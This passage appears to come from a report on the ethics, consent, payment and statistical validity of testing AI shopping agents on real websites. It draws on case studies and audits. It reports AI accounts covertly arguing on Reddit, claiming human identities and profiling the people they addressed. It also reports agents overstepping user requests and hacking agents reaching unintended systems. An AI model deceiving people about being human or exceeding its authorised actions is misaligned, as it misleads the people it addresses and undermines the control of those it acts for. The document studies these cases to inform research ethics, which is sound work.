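A later study, *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), avoided the pretence. It examined how the makers of Android apps handle CCPA requests by having real Californians ask for information they had a right to, using the methods the companies prescribed. The researchers spent over a year working out how to do this ethically and avoided legal questions that would cost money to answer. They accepted that some companies would have to process the requests by hand, but thought the public interest outweighed the burden.

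The nearest equivalent for a shopping agent is a real purchase. The agent buys a frying pan that somebody wants, and the tester pays for it and keeps it. The shop gets a sale, though it may still object to automated visitors. This would work for a few dozen orders but be expensive for thousands, and testing cancellations this way would waste the shop's time.

Some studies still use invented people. *Let My Data Go* (2026) used two to contact each data broker in the study twice. The researchers argued that using real people's identities would have been ethically problematic or would have revealed what the requests were for. Their review board classed the work as not involving human subjects.

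### Faulty patches for Linux

A large community of developers, many of them volunteers, maintains the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They review each proposed change, called a patch, before accepting it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted patches with deliberate mistakes to see whether the reviewers would notice. Machek (2021), writing on the kernel developers' mailing list, quotes a timeline that lists five emails sent under false identities. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the three researchers say that there were three incorrect patches and that none entered the code.

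The researchers say in the letter that they did not ask permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. Telling the reviewers would have spoiled the measurement, but the researchers could have told someone else. When a company tests whether its staff fall for fake phishing emails, managers approve the test and the staff don't know when it will happen. A few senior kernel developers could have approved the study in a similar way and made sure that none of the patches got through. Some volunteers might still have resented the study, since those developers are not their employers.

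The researchers had described their work as a study of the patching process, and they had not asked the people who responded to the patches for permission before testing them. When the community asked to see the three patches, the researchers replied that publishing them would identify those people, and that they were trying to get their consent.

The Linux community reacted in April 2021, after the group sent more patches for a different project. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. Developers had to re-examine 190 patches unrelated to the deceptive study, about 63 for each deliberately faulty one. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota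 Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the Linux Foundation asked the researchers to disclose the faulty patches and withdraw their paper, and they withdrew the paper.

The foundation's technical advisory board confirmed that no deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of Linux. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board's recommendations included an internal review of patches before submission and a guide to good practice that it would write with researchers. Machek asked whether the community also owed the university an apology, because developers had kept calling its 2021 patches malicious after the researchers had apologised for the real deception.

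After the kernel developers discovered three false patches, they no longer trusted the genuine ones. A shop that finds a few invented orders would have the same problem. The kernel developers could at least search for contributions from the university's email addresses, but a shop may not know who is testing on its site or which other orders are false.

### Covert AI comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts join these arguments without revealing that they were AI. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied the comments after moderators released them. The 1,532 comments came from 33 or 34 accounts (the paper gives both figures) and appeared on 1,515 threads.

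For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a model had first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In 657 of the comments (43%), the account claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession, that an AI could not have had.

The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. As with AI Village's emails, people objected to much more than lost time.

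The Zurich researchers told people afterwards, as the fourth waiver condition requires, but that doesn't make up for failing another condition. It's doubtful that they met the third, because researchers can also study AI persuasion with volunteers. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial in which participants debated either a person or an AI model. The model changed minds more effectively when it had personal information about its opponent. A trial like this can't show how people respond when they assume that everyone on a forum is human, but it answers much of the same question. The researchers therefore needed to show that learning the rest justified deceiving people.

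### Invented job applicants

Economists have used invented people for decades to measure discrimination by employers. They write comparable résumés, vary one detail such as the applicant's name, send them to real vacancies and count the replies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by about two percentage points, and the gap varied widely between companies.

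The usual objection is that recruiters spend time on people who don't exist, and that an invented applicant could take an interview slot from a real one. Each employer loses little time. If a recruiter takes a minute to read a résumé, the 5,000 résumés in the first study took about 83 hours in total, but less than four minutes per advertisement. Researchers can limit the harm to real applicants by turning down interviews quickly.

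Unlike the other three cases, these studies have become an accepted method. Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the ethics of social experimentation*, gives discrimination by employers and landlords as an example of research that asking for consent can compromise. An employer that knew about the test would probably behave better than usual, and the worst employers could refuse to take part. The public also has a strong interest in the results, because such discrimination is illegal and individual applicants can rarely prove it.

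### Employers who know the résumés are invented

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) found a way to ask employers before studying them, which they call Incentivized Resume Rating. They tried it with 72 employers that were recruiting students at the University of Pennsylvania.

1. Each employer read 40 résumés and knew that all of them were invented. Software had put the résumés together at random from different grades, jobs, skills and names.
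2. For each one, the employer rated how much it would like to hire the candidate, and separately how likely the candidate would be to accept an offer.
3. The researchers used the ratings to work out what the employer was looking for, then sent it the résumés of ten real students who matched.

The third step gives employers a reason to answer honestly, since careless ratings would get them unsuitable candidates. Kessler and colleagues found that employers valued high grades and good internships but gave little or no credit for ordinary summer jobs. On average, employers were no less interested in women or ethnic minority candidates, but those hiring for science and engineering preferred white men. Employers also expected women and minority candidates to be less likely to accept an offer.

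That last result would be hard to get from a covert study, where the researcher sees only that an employer didn't call back and can't tell whether it disliked the candidate or assumed the candidate would go elsewhere. Incentivized Resume Rating separates these two reasons. It also gives the researcher a score for every résumé, which is more informative than a yes or no.

However, this method can't detect what employers do when they think nobody is watching. An employer that wants to look fair can rate the invented candidates fairly and still reject real ones unfairly, although it would then be matched with candidates it didn't want. Someone rating 40 résumés for a study may also read more carefully than a recruiter with 400 to get through. Employers that don't want their hiring examined can decline to take part, so the method is a poor way to catch a particular company breaking the law.

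Agent developers could offer the same incentive. A shop that agrees to a test and wants to know why agents abandon their baskets has a reason to leave its pages as they are. If it simplified its checkout for the test, it would get a report on a checkout that its customers never use.

### What papers on hacking agents report

AI agents built for penetration testing could seriously damage other people's systems, so the papers that introduce them are a good place to look for careful ethics. Happe and Cito audited 54 of these papers in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), the current version of which covers work up to 2026. They scored each paper on 11 points drawn from the Menlo principles and the 2026 rules of six security conferences.

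Twenty of the papers, or 37%, had a separate ethics section. Another 17 discussed ethics elsewhere, and the remaining 17 did not discuss it. In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that criminals could use their agent too, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against this, such as restricting access to the code. Only four papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead.

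The researchers were much more careful with their own experiments. About 91% described at least one control on the agent, such as a sandbox or a person who confirms its actions. These controls also protect outsiders during the experiment, but they don't stop somebody else from downloading the agent and removing the controls.

Happe and Cito judged that an ethics review was relevant to ten papers, because the research involved people or outside systems, or because the agent reached its target over the public internet. Nine of the ten did not mention a review, and the tenth mentioned only a screening that found no full review was necessary. In four of the nine, the targets were systems built for practice. Happe and Cito included these four papers because an agent with internet access can hit something else by accident, as AISI's agents did in July 2026.

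The audit does not score separately whether a target's owner had agreed, so it doesn't show how often researchers attacked systems without permission. It also measures only what the papers report, and a team may have had a review without mentioning it. It excludes benchmarks and capability evaluations, and so projects like ClawBench.

Happe and Cito recommend involving an ethics board whenever a study affects people or outside systems, even with consent. That makes sense for agent tests because the target's owner can judge the risk to its own system but may not consider the risk to anyone else's. All six conferences can reject a paper over its ethics, so they can enforce such a rule to some extent, but a company can avoid it by not publishing there.

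### The people behind a website

US research rules protect human subjects, meaning living individuals whom a researcher interacts with to collect data, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Websites and AI agents are not human subjects. A developer could therefore test an agent on a marketplace, waste hours of a seller's time, and still argue that the study had no human subjects because it didn't study the seller.

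Humphreys sees the same gap in social science. Ethics reviews focus on individual subjects, so they can miss research on institutions and harm to people who aren't subjects. In his example, researchers work with community groups to find out whether street lights reduce crime in a slum. The criminals are the subjects, but the groups that put up the lights might face retaliation.

The Menlo working group recommends considering whether research could harm people, including those who are not its subjects. On this view, orders, messages and forms need more justification than page visits, because somebody has to deal with them.

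An organisation still has a weaker claim to be asked than a person does. It has no private life, it often has lawyers, and a shop's website exists to attract strangers. These differences matter less for small sites. One person ran the hobby website that received Princeton's email, so deceiving the site meant deceiving that person. Testers also have a reason to prefer small sites, because large companies are more likely to sue, but one false order or alarming message can do more harm to a small site.

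Bystanders' data is a separate problem because the site's operator isn't the only one with a claim to it. Under the Menlo principles, a platform's owner may sometimes consent for its users when asking each user isn't practical. But one member of a group can't consent for the others, and consent to one use of data doesn't cover another. A marketplace could reasonably let a developer keep a screenshot that shows a customer's public review if the developer removes the customer's name. It would have a much weaker basis for letting the developer train a model on customers' messages to sellers.

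*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested different cookie notices on a live website with its owner's involvement. The researchers did not ask visitors beforehand, because they expected most people to ignore a request to opt in. They added a paragraph about the study to the site's privacy policy, removed identifying details from the data and showed visitors a notice after 30 seconds, which anyone who left sooner would have missed. A shop could similarly tell customers if their orders or reviews appeared in an agent's recordings, and offer to have that data deleted.

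The organisation also needs to understand what it is agreeing to. Humphreys recommends giving partner organisations something close to informed consent, including mock tables of results before the study starts. A shop owner who sees "agent failed at checkout in 38 of 50 attempts" in a sample report will understand the possible embarrassment better than one who reads a paragraph about evaluation.

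### Which conditions an agent test can meet

Suppose a developer applies to a review board for a waiver to test a shopping agent on fifty shops without asking them.

The developer could probably satisfy the board that the risk is minimal if the agents only read public pages at a modest speed. Placing orders and sending messages would be harder to defend, even with software that blocks the final request, because the board would have to consider what happens if the agent does something else. A shopping test should be much safer than AISI's hacking test, but the developer would first need evidence of this from a sandbox.

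Whether a waiver meets the condition on rights and welfare depends on what the shops have already said. If a shop's terms prohibit automated visitors, a waiver would override a refusal, which is more serious than acting without an answer. Most large sites prohibit scraping, so the developer would probably have to drop many of its fifty shops.

Telling the shops afterwards is the easiest condition to meet. The developer has a list of the sites and a record of every visit, so it could write to each operator within a week, explain which orders or accounts were false, and offer to delete the recordings. This would take perhaps a few days' work.

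A developer could also pay for an independent review, even though no law requires one. The reviewers would ask who benefits from the evaluation. Publishing an agent's dangerous mistakes helps the public, while a private test that improves a company's checkout success rate mainly helps the company. Most evaluations help both to some extent.

The developer is most likely to fail the third condition, that it could not practicably do the research without a waiver. In the Linux, Reddit and job-applicant studies, the researchers wanted to measure how people behaved when they didn't know about the test. A developer testing a shopping agent wants to measure the agent, so the shop's owner can know everything about the test without affecting whether the agent picks the right frying pan, as long as nobody tells the agent or changes the site for it.

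Once a suitable shop has agreed to take part, asking permission no longer prevents the research. It only takes time and money, and the Belmont commission told researchers not to accept that kind of inconvenience as an excuse. The commission also asked researchers to check whether they needed human subjects at all. By the same reasoning, a developer that can get its answer from a replica shouldn't test on a real shop, even a willing one.

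The developer might object that fifty willing shops would differ from shops in general. This selection bias is a real scientific problem, but it justifies a waiver only for questions that volunteers can't answer. The Menlo working group did not consider it unfair to select organisations for their willingness to cooperate, though it warned that relying on an unrepresentative group can raise fairness concerns.

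Some agent tests do meet the third condition. A researcher testing whether shops charge agents more than they charge people is studying the shops themselves, and has much the same case for secrecy as an economist who sends employers invented résumés. The researcher should still make only as many visits as the question needs, avoid small sites where possible, and tell the shops afterwards.

For tests between these two, the Belmont commission offered a compromise: subjects can agree to take part in research knowing that the researchers will reveal some features only at the end. A shop could agree to 20 test orders in the spring without learning the dates, and leave its bot checks on. One person at the shop would hold the list of test accounts so they could stop an order before the warehouse packed it. The rest of the staff would know that a test was coming, but not in which week.

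## What participants have been paid

A shop that hosts a test gives up staff time and takes on some risk, while the developer gets results it can use. No developer appears to have published what it paid a website to host a test. Yelp charges agents for access, but it is licensing its data, not hosting tests. Payments to individuals are closer precedents. Researchers have paid security professionals and programmers to take part in AI studies, and volunteers who host internet measuring devices earn the right to run their own measurements.

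### What the money is for

If a kitchenware shop with 40 employees agrees to 200 agent runs over four mornings, the developer could be paying it for staff time, bills the test causes, the risk of an accident, or the value of the results. All the sums for this shop are illustrative.

- The shop's staff spend about 18 hours reading the agreement, setting up accounts, following the trial order and briefing the warehouse. They then spend two and a half hours each morning watching the server and checking orders. That makes 28 hours, or $1,400 at $50 an hour. If only the owner can do the work, $50 may be too low.
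- The shop pays a lawyer $600 to read the contract. Serving 6,000 extra pages costs it almost nothing. Other sites would have different bills. A restaurant whose booking firm charges for each reservation would want those charges back.
- Suppose the shop makes $10 on each of its 600 daily orders, and there is a 5% chance that the test takes the site down for a day. The loss would be $6,000, so the risk is worth $300 on average. Nobody has the records to say whether 5% is right, and a shop that can't absorb a $6,000 loss would want more than $300 to accept it.
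- The value of the results depends on what else the developer could do. If a dozen kitchenware shops would serve equally well, none of them can charge much. A site with an unusual feature that agents keep getting wrong could ask for more, since the alternative may be an expensive replica. For this shop, $500 seems reasonable. The price should be higher if the developer wants to train on the recordings.

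These add up to $2,800, or $14 a run.

### Testers, programmers and reviewers

Lin and colleagues paid each of their ten security professionals a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work, or $200 an hour for someone who worked the minimum. The professional who submitted three findings was paid the same as the two who submitted 13, so nobody had a financial reason to pad their list. Eight of the ten submitted only valid findings.

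The Stanford-led team mentions no payment to the university whose network it tested. In return for its IT staff's time, the university learned of 49 different vulnerabilities that the professionals had found. The team thanks Stanford's IT staff, so the university was probably Stanford itself, and a fee would only have moved money within it. A shop with no connection to the developer has less reason to take part without payment.

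Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, paid 16 programmers by the hour for their study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers, who contribute to large open-source projects, each listed tasks they already wanted to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

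METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. They worked for about 490 hours in total, which came to around $74,000, not counting calls and interviews. Most of this money paid for permission to record their screens and bar them from using AI half the time, because they were improving their own projects anyway. A shop would likewise be running its website anyway, so a developer testing an agent there would be paying to interfere with it.

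Becker and colleagues decided against paying a bonus for each finished task because programmers might have split their work into smaller pieces to collect more bonuses, or lowered their standards to finish sooner. Either could have biased the results. They expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond persuading people to take part.

How much pay persuades people to take part depends on the rate. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid $50 an hour to 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. Recruitment became harder because more programmers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

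METR estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. It considers these figures unreliable because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were probably missing. It attributes their absence mainly to programmers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the lower pay likely contributed. The fee had fallen by two-thirds while the burden of taking part had grown. A developer can expect the same problem if it asks a shop to leave its pages unchanged for three months but offers the fee for a one-week test.

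METR (2026) also paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to accept them. It paid by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers rated as high quality, but did not publish the rate. After allowing for inconsistency between reviewers, METR found that the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

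A shop's staff could provide the same kind of check. An automatic grader may pass an order for the right pan, while the warehouse manager notices that the delivery note is in the wrong field, where the driver would never read it. If the developer wants staff to inspect every order this way, it should pay for that time separately, since inspecting an order takes more work than confirming that it exists. METR's bonus for quality would suit this task better than a bonus for each mistake found, which would encourage staff to report trivial ones.

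Rates for ordinary users are lower per session but not always per hour. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) paid people $10 to supervise a simulated agent for about 11 minutes, or roughly $55 an hour. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Studies that pay people to supervise an agent therefore still need to cover the cost of accidents.

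### Bug bounties, where the site pays

In a bug bounty, a company pays testers because it wants to know about its site's flaws. An evaluation of a shopping agent mostly benefits the agent's developer, so the developer should normally pay the site.

Bounties are still the best-documented payments for testing live systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), 562 people shared Microsoft's record total, and the largest single reward was $200,000. HackerOne (2026) reports payments across all companies on its platform. Wordfence (2026), a security firm, pays for reports of flaws in software for WordPress, which many small websites run on. heise's *Google*, a news report on Google's bounties, includes figures for the company's open-source software.

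| Who paid | Period | Total | Reports | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | just over $20 million | 2,531 | about $7,900 |
| Google, open-source software only | 2025 | just under $330,000 | 62 | about $5,300 |
| Companies on HackerOne | July 2025 to June 2026 | $89.1 million | 92,194 | about $970 |
| Wordfence | April 2026 | $37,054 | about 180 | $206 |

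The HackerOne average probably understates the typical payment for a rewarded report, because the number of reports used to calculate it may include valid ones that companies didn't pay for. At that average, the 49 flaws found by the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study would have cost the university about $47,000. This is a rough estimate of what the university received in kind, since some flaws were critical and others minor.

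Microsoft (2025) also rewards reports about its online services that have no specific bounty, and new services qualify as soon as they are released. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay a published rate to any operator whose site its agents disturbed, including operators it never meant to involve. The German moderator who spent a month deleting agents' posts could then have asked the developer for payment, although such a promise would not amount to consent.

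#### What happens when each report earns money

AI has made reports easy to produce, and payment per report has attracted large numbers of them. Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Even in 2025, only 62 of the programme's 192 reports earned a reward.

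Companies have responded by changing what they pay for. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how Google raised its top Android reward and cut its standard rewards for Chrome. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Apple instead limited how many bugs one researcher can file. The security firm Bynario reached the limit after filing 50 bugs in three weeks, so it couldn't promptly report a serious flaw in macOS.

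A panel that paid websites for each agent visit could have a similar problem. Someone could set up fifty nearly identical shops, sell nothing, and collect a fee each time an agent visited. The organisers would have to check that each site had real customers, and would need a reason to reject sites that were technically eligible but useless.

A developer that pays to test its agent on a shop's website might also claim a bounty from the shop if the agent finds a security flaw. The contract should require the developer to report such flaws without charge.

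### Credits for hosting a measuring device

RIPE Atlas is a network of small devices, called probes, that measure internet connections from many places. Volunteers plug a probe into their own network and leave it running. They get credits instead of money, and can spend them on measurements from other people's probes.

Under the rates in RIPE Atlas' *Credits*, a host earns 15 credits for every minute its probe is connected, or 21,600 a day, plus one for each result the probe delivers. Organisations that host a larger device, called an anchor, earn ten times as much. The price of a measurement depends on how much of the network's resources it uses. Checking whether a machine responds costs three credits, and tracing the route data takes to reach it costs 30. One-off measurements cost double, because each has to be scheduled separately.

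Suppose a host traces the route to its own website from five probes, twice an hour for two days. This produces 480 results and uses 14,400 credits, which the host earns by running its probe for 16 hours. Globalping, a similar network, gives hosts 150 extra tests a day for each probe they keep online.

RIPE Atlas hosts earn most of their credits by staying connected, however much other people use their probes. This encourages hosts to be reliable and gives them little reason to attract traffic. A site panel could do the same by rewarding sites for being available on agreed mornings, whether or not a developer sends an agent. A shop that hosted 200 runs might earn 20 of its own, which it could use to test a new checkout page before customers see it.

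RIPE Atlas also lets people send credits to other users, so a host with no use for them can support a researcher. But credits work best when hosts also want measurements. Many probe hosts probably like measuring networks, whereas a hairdresser with a booking page may not want to test it and would prefer cash. Hosting is also more trouble for a shop, because somebody has to cancel the test orders, whereas a probe can be left alone for years.

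### Other things a site might want

The most obvious thing to offer website owners in return is a report on where agents fail on their sites. Loop11 already sells owners tests with AI agents, so at least some will pay for this information. A shop might learn that agents abandon the checkout because the postcode box rejects spaces, and that some human customers probably do the same. Employers who took part in Incentivized Resume Rating received a similar reward, candidates chosen to fit their answers.

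The report is worth less if it takes the shop a lot of work to use. In a HackerOne survey, security leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $100 million said that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average, though HackerOne doesn't specify whether this means hours of work or elapsed time. A shop with 40 employees would get more from three confirmed problems, each with a screenshot and a suggested fix, than from a list of 60 possible ones.

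The developer could go further and fix the postcode box. This would save the shop the cost of hiring someone, but it would give an outsider access to the site's code, and the shop would have to live with the change after the developer leaves. The repair should wait until the test is over so that every run uses the same version of the site.

Early access suits a shop that expects many of its customers to use agents, because the shop could try a new version of the agent a month before release and fix its pages in time. Early access is worth little to a shop whose customers all buy by phone. It could also be unfair to competitors that weren't asked, particularly if it lasted for months.

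When a developer pays a shop with free use of its AI models, $1,000 of usage at list price costs the developer less than $1,000 to provide, so the shop shouldn't value it at $1,000, especially if it wouldn't have bought any. The shop may also come to depend on a product that becomes expensive when the free period ends.

The developer should not offer to have its agent recommend the shop more often, because the agent's users would get worse advice and have no way to know.

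### What papers disclose

Website owners will find little about the going rate in the research literature. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) examined papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). He used a language model to check whether the researchers behind each paper had collected data from people, and about 9% had. Of those papers, 24.6% reported paying participants, 17.5% reported obtaining consent, and 25.8% reported an independent ethics review.

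At NeurIPS, 43.8% of these papers reported consent and 33.6% reported pay. At AAAI, the figures were 2.6% and 19.5%, so papers there were over seven times as likely to report pay as consent. Some researchers presumably obtained consent without reporting it, and the language model may have missed some statements, but a reader can't tell these cases from those in which researchers never asked for consent.

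A paper that mentions pay may still omit details a participant would want, as METR did with the maintainers' hourly rate. A developer that publishes results from consenting sites should report the fee and what it was for, any benefits other than money, and any damages it paid. Otherwise only the developer will know what the previous shop received when it negotiates with the next one.

### When a payment is too large

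Undue inducement means offering someone so much that they overlook a risk they would otherwise have refused to take. Someone short of money might join a drug trial without reading about the side effects, or hide an illness that should have excluded them. Research ethics boards therefore look closely at large payments, particularly to poor people.

The main objection to holding fees down is that people often accept unpleasant or risky work for money, and few people think a high wage makes their agreement invalid. A test that is safe enough to run at $500 is no more dangerous at $5,000. A low fee can also be unfair, since the participants take the risk while the developer keeps most of the benefit. These are good reasons, but they depend on someone other than the participant having checked the risk, and most agent tests have no ethics board to do that.

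The concern doesn't apply directly to a company, which isn't a human subject. A large retailer can have its lawyers and engineers compare the fee with the likely losses, and a high offer is just a good price. The danger is that the person who agrees to the deal benefits while others handle the problems it causes. A marketing manager whose bonus depends on new partnerships may sign for $50,000, while warehouse staff deal with the false orders. Customers and independent sellers also bear some of the risk, and a bigger fee to the company doesn't compensate them.

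An offer of $2,000 might cover a volunteer-run wiki's server bills for several years, so the person who pays those bills has a strong reason to accept. But the volunteers who would clean up after the agents get nothing, and some may resent doing for a company what they used to do for the community. Before accepting, the wiki's administrator should put the offer to its regular editors, including the amount. The editors might agree to a test on a separate copy of the wiki, or ask for the money to go to a charity.

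The concern applies most directly to a sole trader, because the business's money is also the household's. A dog groomer with no bookings in January might accept $3,000 without asking what happens if agents fill the February calendar with fake bookings. Lowering the offer to $300 would protect the groomer's judgement but underpay for the work. It would be better to first reduce the risk by limiting the agents to a few marked appointments, and then pay properly. The developer can also give the groomer a week to decide and pay for an hour with an independent adviser.

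Payment can also affect what participants say after they have agreed to take part. McKee notes that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and that fear of legal trouble or of losing their pay could stop them from reporting risks. A shop that receives its whole fee at the end of a test has reason to fear losing it if it reports a strange order partway through. It should be able to report a problem, or withdraw, without losing money it has already earned.

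### Three contracts for one shop

The developer could pay the kitchenware shop its $2,800 as a flat fee or as $14 for each of the 200 runs. It could also pay $2,500 and promise to cover actual losses up to $20,000. The $300 difference is the average cost of the risk, which the developer would carry instead of the shop.

The table shows what the shop has left after paying for its own time and its lawyer. In the middle column, the developer loses interest after one morning and 50 runs. In the last column, all 200 runs take place, but the test causes a $6,000 loss.

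| | Test goes as planned | Developer stops after 50 runs | Test causes a $6,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $2,800 | $800 | $1,175 | −$5,200 |
| $14 per run | $800 | −$925 | −$5,200 |
| $2,500 plus damage cover | $500 | $875 | $500 |

A flat fee is easy to understand, and the shop knows what it will get. But it gives the developer a reason to fit in as many runs as it can, and the shop a reason to spend as little time on them as possible. The contract therefore needs to set a maximum number of runs and list the checks the shop will do. The developer also loses little if the site goes down, so it may be tempted to save money on supervision.

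Payment per run makes the developer consider whether it needs each run. But the shop does most of its work before the first run, so it loses $925 if the developer stops early. Once that work is done, another morning of 50 runs costs the shop only $125 in staff time and brings in $700. The shop then has a reason to ask for more runs and to ignore small signs of trouble, because it stops earning money when the test stops. The two sides would also have to agree on whether a run that crashes on the home page counts.

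A developer that pays for the damage its agents cause has a strong reason to watch them. The shop has less reason to be careful and might blame the test for an outage that would have happened anyway. The contract can make the shop bear the first $250 of any loss and specify that both sides' logs will be used to decide the cause. It should also cover losses to customers and sellers, who otherwise depend on the shop to pass on the compensation.

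Damage cover is probably worth more to a shop this size than a higher fee, since an accident could cost more than twice what the developer pays. The developer could pay $2,000 of the $2,500 once the trial order has gone through correctly, and the rest at $125 after each morning of testing. The $2,000 covers the preparation, the lawyer and the value of the results, and each $125 covers two and a half hours of staff time. If the shop withdrew after two mornings, it would lose $250 for work it no longer had to do.

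## What results from volunteer sites can show

A developer that pays a kitchenware shop for 200 test runs learns how well its agent buys kitchenware from that shop. The agent's users will send it to thousands of other sites, most of which would never have agreed to the tests. How far the result applies to those sites depends on how much they differ from sites that do agree.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone studies differ from the cases they want to know about. Suppose a share v of all websites volunteers for testing. An agent completes a share V of its tasks on those sites, and would complete a share N on the rest. Its success rate across the whole web is then:

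vV + (1 − v)N

A developer that tests only on volunteers sees V, so its result is too high by:

V − [vV + (1 − v)N] = (1 − v)(V − N)

Suppose 5% of sites volunteer, and the agent succeeds 70% of the time on them and 40% of the time elsewhere. Its success rate across all sites is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 40%, or 41.5%, so the volunteer result overstates it by 28.5 percentage points.

Recruiting more sites of the same kind does little to reduce the error. If 20% of sites volunteered and the two success rates stayed the same, the error would still be 24 points. If the agent did only 10 points better on volunteers, the error would be 9.5 points even if only 5% of sites took part. A developer should therefore focus more on recruiting sites that resemble the unwilling ones than on enlarging the panel.

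The developer doesn't know N. If the agent failed every task on the other 95% of sites, its overall rate would be 3.5%, and if it passed them all, the rate would be 98.5%. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of range with every score in its benchmark of online merchants. Two of its results were 50 out of 100, but one used 15% of the planned evidence and had a range of 7.5 to 92.5, while the other used 90% and had a range of 45 to 55. A developer could print the range beside its volunteer score and explain why it expects the true rate to lie in a narrower part of it.

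Results from volunteer sites seem more likely to be too high than too low, since a site that volunteers probably has an interest in agents and someone who can change its code. They could be too low if some shops volunteer because agents keep failing there. If the results are too high, they are still useful as an upper limit for other sites. An agent that books the wrong table on a fifth of volunteer sites is unlikely to do better on the others.

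Tests run without a site's agreement have selection bias too. ClawBench left out sites that require a phone code. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) removed sites where a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, stopped its agents. A developer that switches from such a list to a panel of volunteer sites replaces one unrepresentative sample with another, although the first at least doesn't depend on what the operators want.

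#### Comparing two agents

Results from volunteer sites can rank agents in the wrong order, because they can inflate one agent's score more than another's. Suppose agent A succeeds on 70% of tasks on volunteer sites and 40% elsewhere, while agent B, which handles awkward pages better, succeeds on 65% and 50%. A scores five points higher on the volunteer sites. But if 5% of sites volunteer, A succeeds on 41.5% of tasks across the whole web and B on about 50.8%.

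Comparing two versions of one agent is safer, because they tend to have similar weaknesses. But an update that only improves how the agent handles bot checks would show no benefit on sites that had switched those checks off.

### Why ten sites are too few

Tasks on the same site tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent can't operate the date picker on a restaurant's site, it will fail all 15 booking tasks there, and the developer will learn about only one problem from those 15 failures. Statisticians measure this with a number called ρ (rho), which is 0 if results from the same site are no more alike than results from different sites, and 1 if all the tasks on a site pass or fail together.

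The design effect shows how much information the developer loses through this. With m tasks on each site, it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the developer has 150 tasks. If they are spread evenly over ten sites, the design effect is 2.4 and the effective sample size is about 63, compared with 150 if each task is on a different site. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with ten sites and 7 with 150.

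Writing more tasks for the same ten sites soon adds little. If ρ is 0.1, having 1,500 tasks raises the effective sample only to about 94, and no number of tasks can raise it past 100. The kitchenware shop's 200 runs all count as evidence about that shop, but by the same formula they provide less evidence about other sites than ten unrelated tasks would.

A ρ of 0.1 is probably not too pessimistic. When Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on 535 tasks across 15 sites, its success rate ranged from 35% to 100% by site. If the rates for the other 13 sites are spread fairly evenly between those extremes, ρ is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Even at 0.1, the effective sample is about 120 tasks.

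Testing one task on each of 150 sites would give the most information per task, but it would require 150 agreements. Testing three tasks on each of 50 sites requires a third as many agreements and still gives an effective sample of 125. Neither design reduces selection bias. A panel of 150 volunteer sites can give a precise estimate of the success rate on willing sites, even when the rate on other sites is 30 percentage points lower.

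### Failures that are not the agent's fault

An agent may fail on a live site because it made a mistake, because the site refused to serve it, or because the site left out information it needed. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these causes. De Valois-Franklin and his co-authors, all at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, try to separate them by keeping the task the same and comparing merchants.

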